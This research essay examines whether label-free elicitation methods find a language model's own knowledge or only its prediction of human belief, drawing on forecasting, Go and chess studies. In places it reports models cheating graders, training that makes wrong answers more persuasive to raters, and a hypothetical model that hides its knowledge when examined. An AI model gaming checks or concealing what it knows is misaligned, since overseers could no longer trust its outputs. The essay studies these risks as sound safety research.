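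The training set-up partly explains the gap in predicting winners. Silver and colleagues gave the winner only 1% as much weight when training on human games, to stop the network from overfitting to the results. The two networks therefore differed in how much they learned from outcomes as well as in whose moves they were trained on.

A network trained without any human games still predicted about half of the professionals' moves. Strong players often find the best move, so a network that also finds it will often predict theirs. The self-taught program also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known. Researchers have since taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a related program.

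Language models don't start from random parameters, though, so AlphaGo Master is a closer match. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level. It lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, but it also used hand-designed inputs, so human data may not be the reason. Match results also can't show how much of its model of human play remained in the network.

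### Forecasts, prices and what happened

Forecasting is harder than Go, but it offers a similar contrast. The price on a prediction market reflects what traders collectively believe about an event, and the resolution records what happened. If a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens trades at 70 cents, the implied probability is about 70%.

Turtel and colleagues trained models on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a larger run, on another 100,000 questions generated by computer. They tested the models on 1,265 later questions.

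| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

Outcome-based training made a small model more accurate than o1, which was probably at least ten times its size, but the market price was still far more accurate than any model. A model that had learned only to predict the price would have earned more reward than the trained forecaster did. On these questions, the reward therefore favoured predicting human belief over using the model's own knowledge.

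The researchers also simulated trading, with each model buying one share per question on whichever side it thought the market had underpriced. The trained model earned $52 and o1 earned $39, which suggests that both had some information that the price did not reflect. However, the simulation used the last quoted price and excluded only markets with no trading, so some prices may have been out of date.

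Single outcomes are also a noisy signal. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the model assigns it 60% while the crowd assigns it 80%. Over many such events, the model's Brier score averages 0.24 and the crowd's averages 0.28, where lower is better. But the crowd's forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. It takes roughly 100 such questions before the model's advantage is twice as large as the random variation.

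Because of this noise, Levy (2026) deliberately trained on human belief in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, using the market price as the correct answer for 512 of Polymarket's most heavily traded questions. He first tested how much noise matters with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for giving the right number. The other treated that number as a percentage chance and showed the model only a random result, which was 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise. The noisy version learned nearly as well as the exact one in one run, but in the other it did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

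Levy's 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. He concludes that prices are a better training signal than outcomes. But he measured success by distance from the price, so the result shows that a small model can learn to predict what traders think. In the example above, a reward based on the price would penalize the model's more accurate forecast on every question.

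Other researchers have had better results training on outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on outcomes alone. Its Brier score improved by 27%, its calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen) fell by half, and it beat a model with seven times as many parameters.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these questions became more accurate and better calibrated, and matched much larger models. Rewarding only correct answers made its stated probabilities worse than useless. Using only an adapted Brier score as the reward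 led it to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, on about 40% of questions. Combining the two rewards cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

### Do trained forecasters copy the crowd?

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model without showing it the market price. The model had to search for its own evidence, and filters removed anything published after the forecast date. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254, where lower is better, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and higher scores for three other commercial models. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than any of them. On the 104 questions where the price had been between 30 and 70 cents, the trained model scored 0.274 and the crowd scored 0.232.

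When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the price, every model's forecasts moved towards it. The models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, compared with the crowd's 0.189, and none reliably beat the crowd. Removing the price worsened each model's score by much more than training improved it. A forecasting score is therefore weak evidence of a model's own knowledge unless we know whether the model could see what people thought.

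This complicates recent claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute cautioned that it had last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, made this its main objection in *Not So Fast*. The human lead has also narrowed in live competition. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *AI forecasting in 2026*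 notes that professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on another Metaculus test.

On the institute's benchmark, forecasters can see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that price. On the benchmark's index, higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
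|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters passed a test without the correction. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the market price doesn't reveal how a system arrived at it. The system may have used the price it was shown or looked up a newer one, and outside entrants don't publish their prompts.

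*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint, covers 25 rounds of the same benchmark. It finds that the leading models have continued to add almost no information to the market price as they have grown, whereas superforecasters added far more in the one round with published human forecasts. A model could therefore match superforecasters while mostly reproducing human belief.

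Trading profits would be better evidence that a system knows something the market doesn't. FutureSearch bets where its AI disagrees with the market, and its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September 2026. That is a short record for one portfolio, and people hear more about successful traders than unsuccessful ones. Market prices may also become a worse record of human belief as they come to partly reflect other models' forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, founders of forecasting companies say that AI already influences some trading and may soon dominate prediction markets.

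### New knowledge or better-chosen answers

The argument for outcomes also assumes that the reward strengthens a model's picture of the world, when it might only change which answers the model gives. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained on verifiable maths and coding problems did better on a single attempt, but that with enough attempts the original models caught up or overtook them. They concluded that the training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia later reported that, after longer training, models solved some problems that the originals had failed on every attempt.

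Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2% of its attempts. Over 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of giving it at least once. If training raises the 2% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful without learning anything new. Because the knowledge was already there, a label-free method might have found it without the training, but the training may not have made it any easier to find.

A reward for correct answers also can't directly strengthen an answer that the model never writes. For 9% of the questions in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the correct answer never came up in 1,000 attempts, although a probe ranked it first. The reward may still strengthen such answers indirectly, by improving the way the model reasons.

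The forecasting studies show both kinds of change. Afifi and colleagues found improvements in the model's conduct. The largest and most reliable gains were in calibration and in how often it submitted a forecast, which rose from 79% to almost 100%. It also searched less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. Chandak and colleagues found larger gains in accuracy, including 25 percentage points for one model that had not previously gone through reinforcement learning. Their main model's long-term forecasts also contradicted one another less, with a 44% improvement on a measure of whether a trader could profit from the inconsistencies. The model's beliefs may have become more coherent, or it may have learned to state probabilities more carefully. Measuring salience before and after training would address this question directly.

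### From questions with answers to questions without

Label-free methods are needed only for questions that won't resolve soon, so training on real outcomes has to help with those questions too. Chandak and colleagues found that it also improved calibration on three standard tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. The effect can therefore spread between subjects, but all three tests have answer keys, so the result doesn't show whether the effect extends to questions without known answers.

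Conditional forecasts are harder to check than ordinary ones. For example, a forecaster might estimate how the chance of a stock market crash depends on who wins an election, but only one candidate takes office, so nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an early test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. Experts told the author they expected gradual improvement. The systems had not necessarily trained on outcomes, so the test shows only that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't automatically carry over to conditional questions.

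Outcome-based training also can't rule out that the model relies on a feature for people's eventual beliefs, a better-informed version of human belief than the crowd's, instead of a feature for truth. People learn the answer when a question resolves, so on every training question the truth matches what informed people will later believe, and the two features would earn the same reward. They would differ only on questions that people never settle or settle wrongly, where supervisors would most need the model's own knowledge.

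In the data of Chandak and colleagues, for example, each correct answer comes word for word from a news article, so training rewards the model for predicting what a journalist reported. Such reports are nearly always right about who became prime minister, but they may be wrong about why a government fell.

### The grader as a third competitor

Checks on outcomes can be wrong. A test suite may miss a bug, or a program that compares answers may reject a correct one. A model can earn reward by learning what the grader accepts, which may differ both from what is true and from what people believe.

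Suppose a grader marks 5% of answers wrongly in a predictable way. A model that is right 80% of the time can gain up to 18 percentage points of reward by learning more about the world, but once it knows every answer, it can gain only by learning the grader's mistakes. The pressure to model the grader therefore becomes relatively stronger as a model's knowledge improves, unless the mistakes are random and can't be learned.

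During training, Chandak and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether an answer matched the reported one. They checked its decisions by hand and found at least 95% of them correct. The questions caused more trouble, because over 40% of those that had passed earlier checks contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. After they removed the leaks, training improved the model.

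Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, published an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. With such a wide range, it is unclear how much of the model's success comes from doing the task and how much from satisfying the check.

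"The grader would accept this" is another feature that label-free methods could pick up instead of truth, provided that the grader accepts exactly one of two opposite answers. Outcome-based training could therefore make human belief less prominent without making truth the most prominent feature. The grader does not have to be a program. *FutureWorld* (2026) distinguishes training on outcomes from training in which a rubric scores how the model arrived at its forecast. A rubric brings human judgement back into the reward, so the model can learn what the rubric's writers consider good forecasting.

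### What approval rewards

Training on approval directly favours the rater's beliefs. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and other researchers found that such training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. People with limited time to check had more trouble spotting errors after the training, although the model had not become better at the tasks. To do this, a model needs some representation of what raters notice, but it need not know that an answer is wrong, because training may favour a style that people trust.

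Training on preferences may also make different models' errors more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), a workshop paper, reports that ten AI forecasters provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. For forecasters of equal accuracy, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of any two. At that level, even an unlimited number of forecasters would be worth less than 1.5 independent ones. The paper attributes the correlation to preference training. Models would probably share errors if this training pulled them all towards the same raters' views, but a shared habit of hedging could have the same effect.

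A model may agree with a wrong answer even on a task it can surely do. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was only 52.6% accurate at checking people's answers to one-digit addition problems, because it so often agreed with wrong ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible remedy on this model.

### Telling a model who is judging

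Harris and colleagues observe that feedback is often wrong in systematic ways. In August 2026 they proposed describing the evaluator in each training prompt, including how reliable it is, so that the model can learn how the right response depends on who is judging. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. They hope the model will then draw on knowledge that weaker evaluators never rewarded.

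In the addition experiment, a number s described how much the evaluator liked agreement, and the rewards were as follows.

| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who gives agreement no weight. The share of false agreement was 21.6%, against 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. A control trained with shuffled descriptions did no better than the model trained without any. But the model learned to respond strongly to the description in only six of nine training runs.

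The rewards also made the task easier than the name "stronger oversight" suggests. Rejecting a wrong answer earns more than accepting it whenever s is below 1, which covers half the training examples if s is spread evenly over its range. The model had therefore already seen many evaluators who preferred the truth, and only had to continue the pattern. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so the experiment did not require knowledge that the evaluators lacked.

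In the second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained another small model on political articles written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The prompt described the article's viewpoint during training and asked for an unbiased one in the test. The model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without these descriptions. Its score before any of this training was 82.0%, so the descriptions recovered a little under half of the drop caused by the biased articles. The grader was a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured similar writing.

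Harris and colleagues present the method as a way to reach the direct translator. But the description of an ideal evaluator could also elicit the model's prediction of what a very careful person would conclude. The Alignment Research Center raised the same difficulty about training on increasingly careful evaluators. For sums and political balance, the direct translator and this prediction give the same response. They differ only when even the most careful person would miss the truth, and neither experiment included such a case.

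## Knowledge no human has, and facts people get wrong

One-digit sums and balanced political articles cannot distinguish the truth from what a careful person would conclude, because a careful person gets both right. Distinguishing the two requires questions that even careful people confidently get wrong or cannot answer. A model of human belief should give a firm answer where people are confidently wrong and, at least in principle, no answer where they have none.

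### Three classes of question

Doctors, for example, were once confidently wrong about what causes stomach ulcers. In 1980 they commonly blamed stress and acid, but a few years later Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most ulcers to a bacterium.

| What people think | Example | Model's own knowledge | Model of human belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know the answer | Does the Earth orbit the Sun? | Yes | Yes |
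| They are confidently wrong | Does stress cause most stomach ulcers? (asked in 1980) | No, if the model has put the evidence together | Yes |
| They have no view | Does this new compound bind to that protein? | Yes or no, if the model can infer it | Undecided |

On questions people can answer, the model's own knowledge and its model of human belief agree, so no method can tell them apart. People can write reliable labels only for these questions. Burns and colleagues tested whether such labels help with harder questions. They fine-tuned models on solutions to easy chess puzzles, with a maximum difficulty rating set between 800 and 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The models did about the same as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty. Even when this works,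 training on easy questions rewards expert opinion as much as truth.

On questions people get wrong, the feature for the model's own knowledge and the feature for human belief give opposite answers, both with certainty. Both features also reverse their answers when a statement is negated, so a method that uses no labels finds whichever is more prominent. Researchers can check which one it found only if they know that people are wrong, and by then the best-informed writers usually know it too. A model trained on today's text can get the ulcer question right by predicting what a doctor would say, so a collection of popular myths separates truth from popular opinion but not from expert opinion.

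An experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that a wrong opinion can compete strongly with a model's own knowledge when the opinion is easy to find. They added the small model's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct" or "incorrect", followed by "What do you think?" They then trained the large model on the small model's labels as before. It recovered 0.2% of the performance gap, compared with about 20% when the prompts did not contain the answer. When training included the term that rewards confidence, adding the answer cut recovery from about 80% to 4.6%. Because training rewarded copying, the experiment is weak evidence about methods that use no labels. It does suggest that the earlier results depended on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict, and popular human mistakes may be easy to predict.

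On questions where people have no view, the feature for the model's own knowledge and the feature for human belief should represent different levels of certainty. A researcher could in principle detect that difference without knowing the answer.

### One model, four sets of questions

How well a label-free method appears to work depends on which questions it is tested on. Suppose a hypothetical model is tested on several sets of 100 yes-or-no questions. The model's own knowledge is right on every question people can answer and on 90% of the rest. Human belief is right on the questions people can answer, wrong on those they misjudge, and right half the time when they have no view and guess.

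| People know / are wrong / have no view | Own knowledge is right | Human belief is right | The two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 99 | 92.5 | 93 |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 96 | 70 | 72 |
| 20 / 70 / 10 | 92 | 25 | 32 |
| 20 / 10 / 70 | 92 | 55 | 56 |

On the 90/5/5 set, a method that returned human belief would score 92.5% and look like a success. A method that returned the model's own knowledge with a few errors could get the same score, so we can't tell from the score which feature a method found.

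As the questions get harder for people, the model's own accuracy falls only from 99% to 92%, while its agreement with human belief falls as low as 32% on questions that people get wrong. When people mostly have no view, agreement is 56%, which is close to chance. A feature that disagrees with people half the time may therefore contain either superhuman knowledge or nothing of interest.

Researchers also can't fill in the accuracy columns for questions nobody has answered, so they need some sign of the model's own knowledge that doesn't depend on an answer key.

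### The "don't know" test

In December 2022, Burns proposed a way to tell a superhuman model's own beliefs from its predictions of what a human would say. Suppose researchers have narrowed the model's truth-like features to these two but don't know which is which. They can then test both features on hard questions that only the model can answer. The feature for human answers should assign about 50% each to "true" and "false", while the feature for the model's own beliefs should strongly favor one.

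One reader objected that a simulated human could be quite confident on questions where the two features disagree. People are often sure of an answer when they think they have all the relevant information, even if someone is deceiving them or they have missed a subtle fact the model picked up. In the SmartVault, for example, a person who sees the diamond on camera is confident it is there. Burns replied that researchers can choose to ask only questions on which people have no real opinion. The reader accepted that this might work.

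The reply holds only if a model's prediction of human belief reflects what people in general think. A language model learns from what people write, and people without an opinion on a question seldom write about it. Hardly anyone today has a view on how many people died in the invented mill-town flood of 1911, but every web page that gives a figure states it as fact. A model could therefore confidently predict that people believe the figure is 200, when almost everyone surveyed would answer "don't know". The test needs questions on which nobody has written an opinion, which is a much stricter requirement than questions on which few people have one.

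It is easy to think of questions on which humans have no opinion, but the model usually can't answer them either. Nobody has written about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, and a model could not work it out from any amount of text. Both features would then be undecided, so the test would show nothing. The useful questions are those where the text contains the evidence but nobody has drawn the conclusion, such as the 47 deaths that can be inferred by combining the register, the payroll and the hospital ledger.

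The test can work even if the model doesn't know every answer. If the model can answer only 10% of 200 questions that no human can answer, the feature for its own knowledge should still give a firm reading on about 20 of them, and the feature for human belief on none. But a firm reading doesn't prove knowledge, because models can be overconfident about questions they cannot answer. An irrelevant feature, such as one that detects a particular word at the end of the prompt, is also just as firm on unanswerable questions as on easy ones, so the test only works if researchers have already eliminated such features.

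The simulated person may also be an imagined expert. Suppose that in 1980 no doctor had considered whether antibiotics would cure ulcers. A model trained on the medical text of that time could still simulate a specialist who reasons from the accepted theory and concludes that antibiotics would not help, because they don't reduce acid or stress. This answer would be confident and wrong, even though no real person held it. If the model's own knowledge pointed to a bacterium, both features would be firm, and the test could not show which was which.

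If the imagined expert instead draws on everything the model knows, the expert gives the same answer as the model. The test then can't separate the features on that question, but confusing them there does no harm.

Contrast-consistent search can also make a probe for human belief seem certain about questions on which people have no opinion, because its confidence loss penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Suppose the probe's signal is 3 or −3 on questions where people have a view, and 0.1 or −0.1 where they have none. A signal of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.525. If training multiplies the probe's weights by 50, that signal becomes 5 and the probability becomes 0.993. Researchers would have to compare signal strengths to see that the signal is a thirtieth as strong on questions where people have no view as on the others.

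Internal coherence maximization, which scores labels by how well a model predicts them from one another, might benefit from such questions without any separate test. If the model gives a true label a probability of 0.9 and a label that reflects a human guess a probability of 0.5, each question raises the score of the true labels by 0.59 nats relative to the human guesses. Twenty questions add about 12 nats, far more than the 1.34 nats by which human beliefs outscored the truth in the earlier example with ten disputed questions. This advantage disappears if the rival labels come from an imagined expert, whose opinions may be as predictable as the truth.

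The same reader raised a worry that no choice of questions would solve. A model that understands when it is in training might learn to do superhuman work in training but, when people examine it, compute only what the human simulator would believe. A test would then find no active feature for the model's own knowledge. Burns excludes this case by assuming that the model does not try to hide its representations.

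### When the answers are already in the training text

Measuring how well a method elicits superhuman knowledge requires questions with known answers, but if somebody knew the answers, the model may have read them. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. For example, they thought it highly likely that GPT-4's training text contained questions similar to the simple science questions in their tests. A superhuman model might instead acquire some abilities without ever seeing anyone display them, for instance through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit, so results on today's tasks may be too optimistic. They also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work best on tasks that the model predicts are likely to appear in text.

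Wen and colleagues' search for superhuman ability shows how hard leakage is to avoid. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience labeled some of the pairs.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, on 48 pairs meant as examples for the model | 53.8% |
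| People, on 100 test pairs | 60% |
| Model trained on labels from GPT-4o | 77.0% |
| Model trained on labels from internal coherence maximization | 79.7% |
| Model trained on correct labels | 80.5% |

The label-free method elicited nearly everything that correct labels could. If it had instead predicted what the five people would say, it would have scored about 60%. So on this task, the model's knowledge was more salient to the method than its model of ordinary readers' guesses.

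This is weaker evidence about superhuman knowledge than it seems, because bloggers know their own gender and many of them state it. Posts mention a husband or a wife, and web pages include names and profiles. Pretraining data therefore contains a lot of text along with its author's gender, and a model lowers its loss by learning to predict one from the other. The model outperformed five readers, but other people had, in effect, supplied millions of answers to the task. The labels also come from the bloggers' own statements, so the correct answer here is what the author believes.

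The score also doesn't require insight that people lack. If 17 people each guess correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 80% of the time. A model could do as well by learning the clues readers use and applying them more consistently than any one reader.

Wen and colleagues could not check whether the test data appeared in the training text of the Llama models they used. They pointed out that without examples the models scored close to chance on the three standard benchmarks, between 48% and 60%, and that other researchers had found serious leakage in Qwen models but not in Llama. The comparisons they used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet were certainly not in that model's pretraining text. This makes it less likely that the models had memorized test items, but leakage in the sense of Burns and colleagues requires only that similar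 questions appeared with their answers.

Burns and colleagues avoided leakage in one test by using vision networks trained with DINO, a method that uses images without labels or captions, so the training data contained no examples of people classifying pictures. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the weak supervisor. They trained linear probes on the DINO networks' activations with AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images and tested the probes on another 10,000.

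| Student network | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The students recovered about half the gap, much as GPT-4 did on language tasks, so weak labels can bring out knowledge that a network has never seen expressed. But the probes still needed AlexNet's labels, and AlexNet had learned from human ones. A network that has seen only images also has no model of what people say about them, so the experiment removes the rival feature along with the leakage. It doesn't show whether a network's own knowledge or its model of human belief would be more salient if it had both.

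### Knowledge that may not come in sentences

DINO's knowledge had no connection to words until the probes linked them. Burns worried that a language model's superhuman knowledge could be similar, and compared it to the concepts of MuZero, a program that learned to play board games without human examples. Christiano said that this worry concerned him most, and he wanted to know whether label-free methods work on networks that play Go. A method that pairs each statement with its negation cannot be used on such a network, because its inputs are board positions, not statements.

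Researchers have nevertheless found ways to extract knowledge from a game-playing network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that the program has and people lack. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and explores many continuations before each move. The search for concepts took four steps:

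1. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines it had explored and judged worse.
2. They looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred line scored higher at each step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. They favoured directions that used as few activations as possible.
3. They kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that another AI system got better at similar positions after seeing examples of it.
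4. They kept it only if it was novel, meaning that it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in games between people.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers fed 17,184 positions through the network and measured the rank of its activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they varied. Positions from AlphaZero's games had a lower rank than positions from grandmasters' games at the input, but a higher rank at two late layers. The researchers took this as a sign that those layers might hold concepts absent from human play.

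One concept shows why such knowledge is hard to put into words. In the example position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and reduces the pressure on the king, but no other plan keeps White's advantage. The researchers could describe the concept only roughly, as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board, and warned that such labels oversimplify.

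The researchers therefore taught the concepts through examples. Four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar ones, and tried again. They found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. There were only four players, and some of the gain could have come from practice with this type of puzzle. But the players also said they understood and appreciated the plans, so people can learn at least some machine knowledge without having it put into words.

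Schut and colleagues found the concepts without human labels by using AlphaZero's own preferences as the contrast. They could also filter out human knowledge by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games, since AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The equivalent comparison is harder for a language model, which learned almost everything it knows from text written by people. The concepts also differ from truth-like features because they help choose plans, and plans are not true or false.

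A network that teaches itself can arrive at some of the same ideas as humans without ever encountering them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The lower scores could mean that the network has replaced human concepts with its own, or that it still uses them in a form the researchers' method could not read. In either case, a feature for what a human would think may be harder to find in the deeper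 layers, where the network's play is strongest.

A language model, unlike a chess network, has words for much of what it computes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, asks how much of a model's internal activity is ready to be put into words. The method, which the researchers call the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations h at one layer and token would change the model's final activations at that token and every later one. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts:

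J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

score for each word = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here W is the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before that step. Averaging over many prompts keeps the general tendency and removes effects specific to one context. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later. For example, when a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

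Most of the model's features lie outside this verbalizable part. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, which made the model, recalling simple facts doesn't depend on this part either. So a language model can rely on a fact without representing it in the form it uses to reason and report.

According to Anthropic, the verbalizable patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, so a measure of salience that looks for the greatest variation could miss them. A probe trained on labels could still find them. The lens can show only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, though the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. A concept that people have no name for, such as AlphaZero's queen manoeuvre, would at best appear as a collection of related words.

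Other findings are more encouraging for label-free methods. The lens showed the model identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence, so knowledge can reach the verbalizable part from an input other than ordinary sentences. However, people have published the functions of many proteins next to their sequences, so this may also be pretraining leakage. The researchers also compared a model before and after its training as an assistant, and found that the trained model's verbalizable part marked its own answers as fictional when it played another character. Such a marker may not separate the model's own view from that of a well-informed human, since an expert's opinion is not fiction.

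### Mathematics that nobody has proved

If a model proved a theorem that no person had proved, the proof would be superhuman knowledge stated in words. The model could write it in ordinary prose or in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true without relying on human judgment, although a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the original question. Readers can mistake a persuasive prose proof for a correct one, so a prose proof does not establish its conclusion until someone has checked it.

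A question without a proof also isn't always a question without a human view. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. Nobody found an exception for almost two centuries, until a computer search in 1966 by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin produced one:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A model trained on mathematical writing from before 1966 would have had good reason to predict that mathematicians believed the conjecture. On a famous open problem, the feature for human belief may therefore represent a definite opinion, and the "don't know" test would fail. The test works better on obscure statements that nobody has considered.

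A proof also doesn't show that the model knew the answer when it first read the question. By trial and error, a model can find a proof that its initial activations did not represent. A label-free method applied to the bare statement might have found nothing, or only a guess based on what mathematicians expect. Once the proof is in the context, the human feature changes too, because a competent reader who sees a valid proof will accept the result. People need label-free methods least for superhuman knowledge that a model can prove. The methods matter more for claims that a model's representations support but that it cannot prove, such as that a new compound will bind to a protein.

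## Experiments that could settle the question

Nobody can check a label-free method on questions that only the model can answer, so researchers test such methods on questions with known answers and add something that could draw the method away from the truth. Canavan and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, comparing a range of methods on Llama 3.1 base models.

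Some methods used only prompts. The simplest asked the model whether a claim was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Another, called bootstrapping, had the model label a set of questions, put those labels into the prompt as examples, and had the model relabel the questions, several times over. Bootstrapping was a substitute for internal coherence maximization that took less compute. Other methods used probes, including contrast-consistent search, the top principal component, and an "easy-to-hard" probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers also combined the easy labels with the consistency loss, and pooled 128 or 256 weak probes into ensembles. For comparison, they gave some prompts and probes the correct labels.

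The label-free probes also relied partly on labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman model would not have. The researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true" and to choose the layer on which contrast-consistent search did best on the maths problems.

### A professor's opinion and other distractions

In the first test, an eight-billion-parameter model had to judge which of two solutions to a school maths problem was better, where only one was right. The researchers then attached an irrelevant cue to a randomly chosen solution.

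| Cue | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says a professor gave the same answer | Falls by more than 10 percentage points |
| The solution has extra punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement lowered accuracy the most because it is the most salient of the three cues. Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect a sensible change in the model's own view, since a professor's opinion is evidence. Suppose the model gives the first solution a 75% chance of being right and has learned that professors are right 90% of the time. If a professor prefers the second solution, the model should now give that one a 75% chance. The professor's opinion was random in this experiment, but the model had no way of knowing that.

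That explanation doesn't work for the test on LIAR, where political leaning and accuracy are uncorrelated. Every method except the ensembles of principal components followed political leaning, even when the prompt asked for factual correctness. On comments from a news site, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. These results show that a label-free method can track something other than what the prompt asks for, but political leaning is a property of the statement itself, not a human belief about whether it is true.

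The last test used a 70-billion-parameter model and mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

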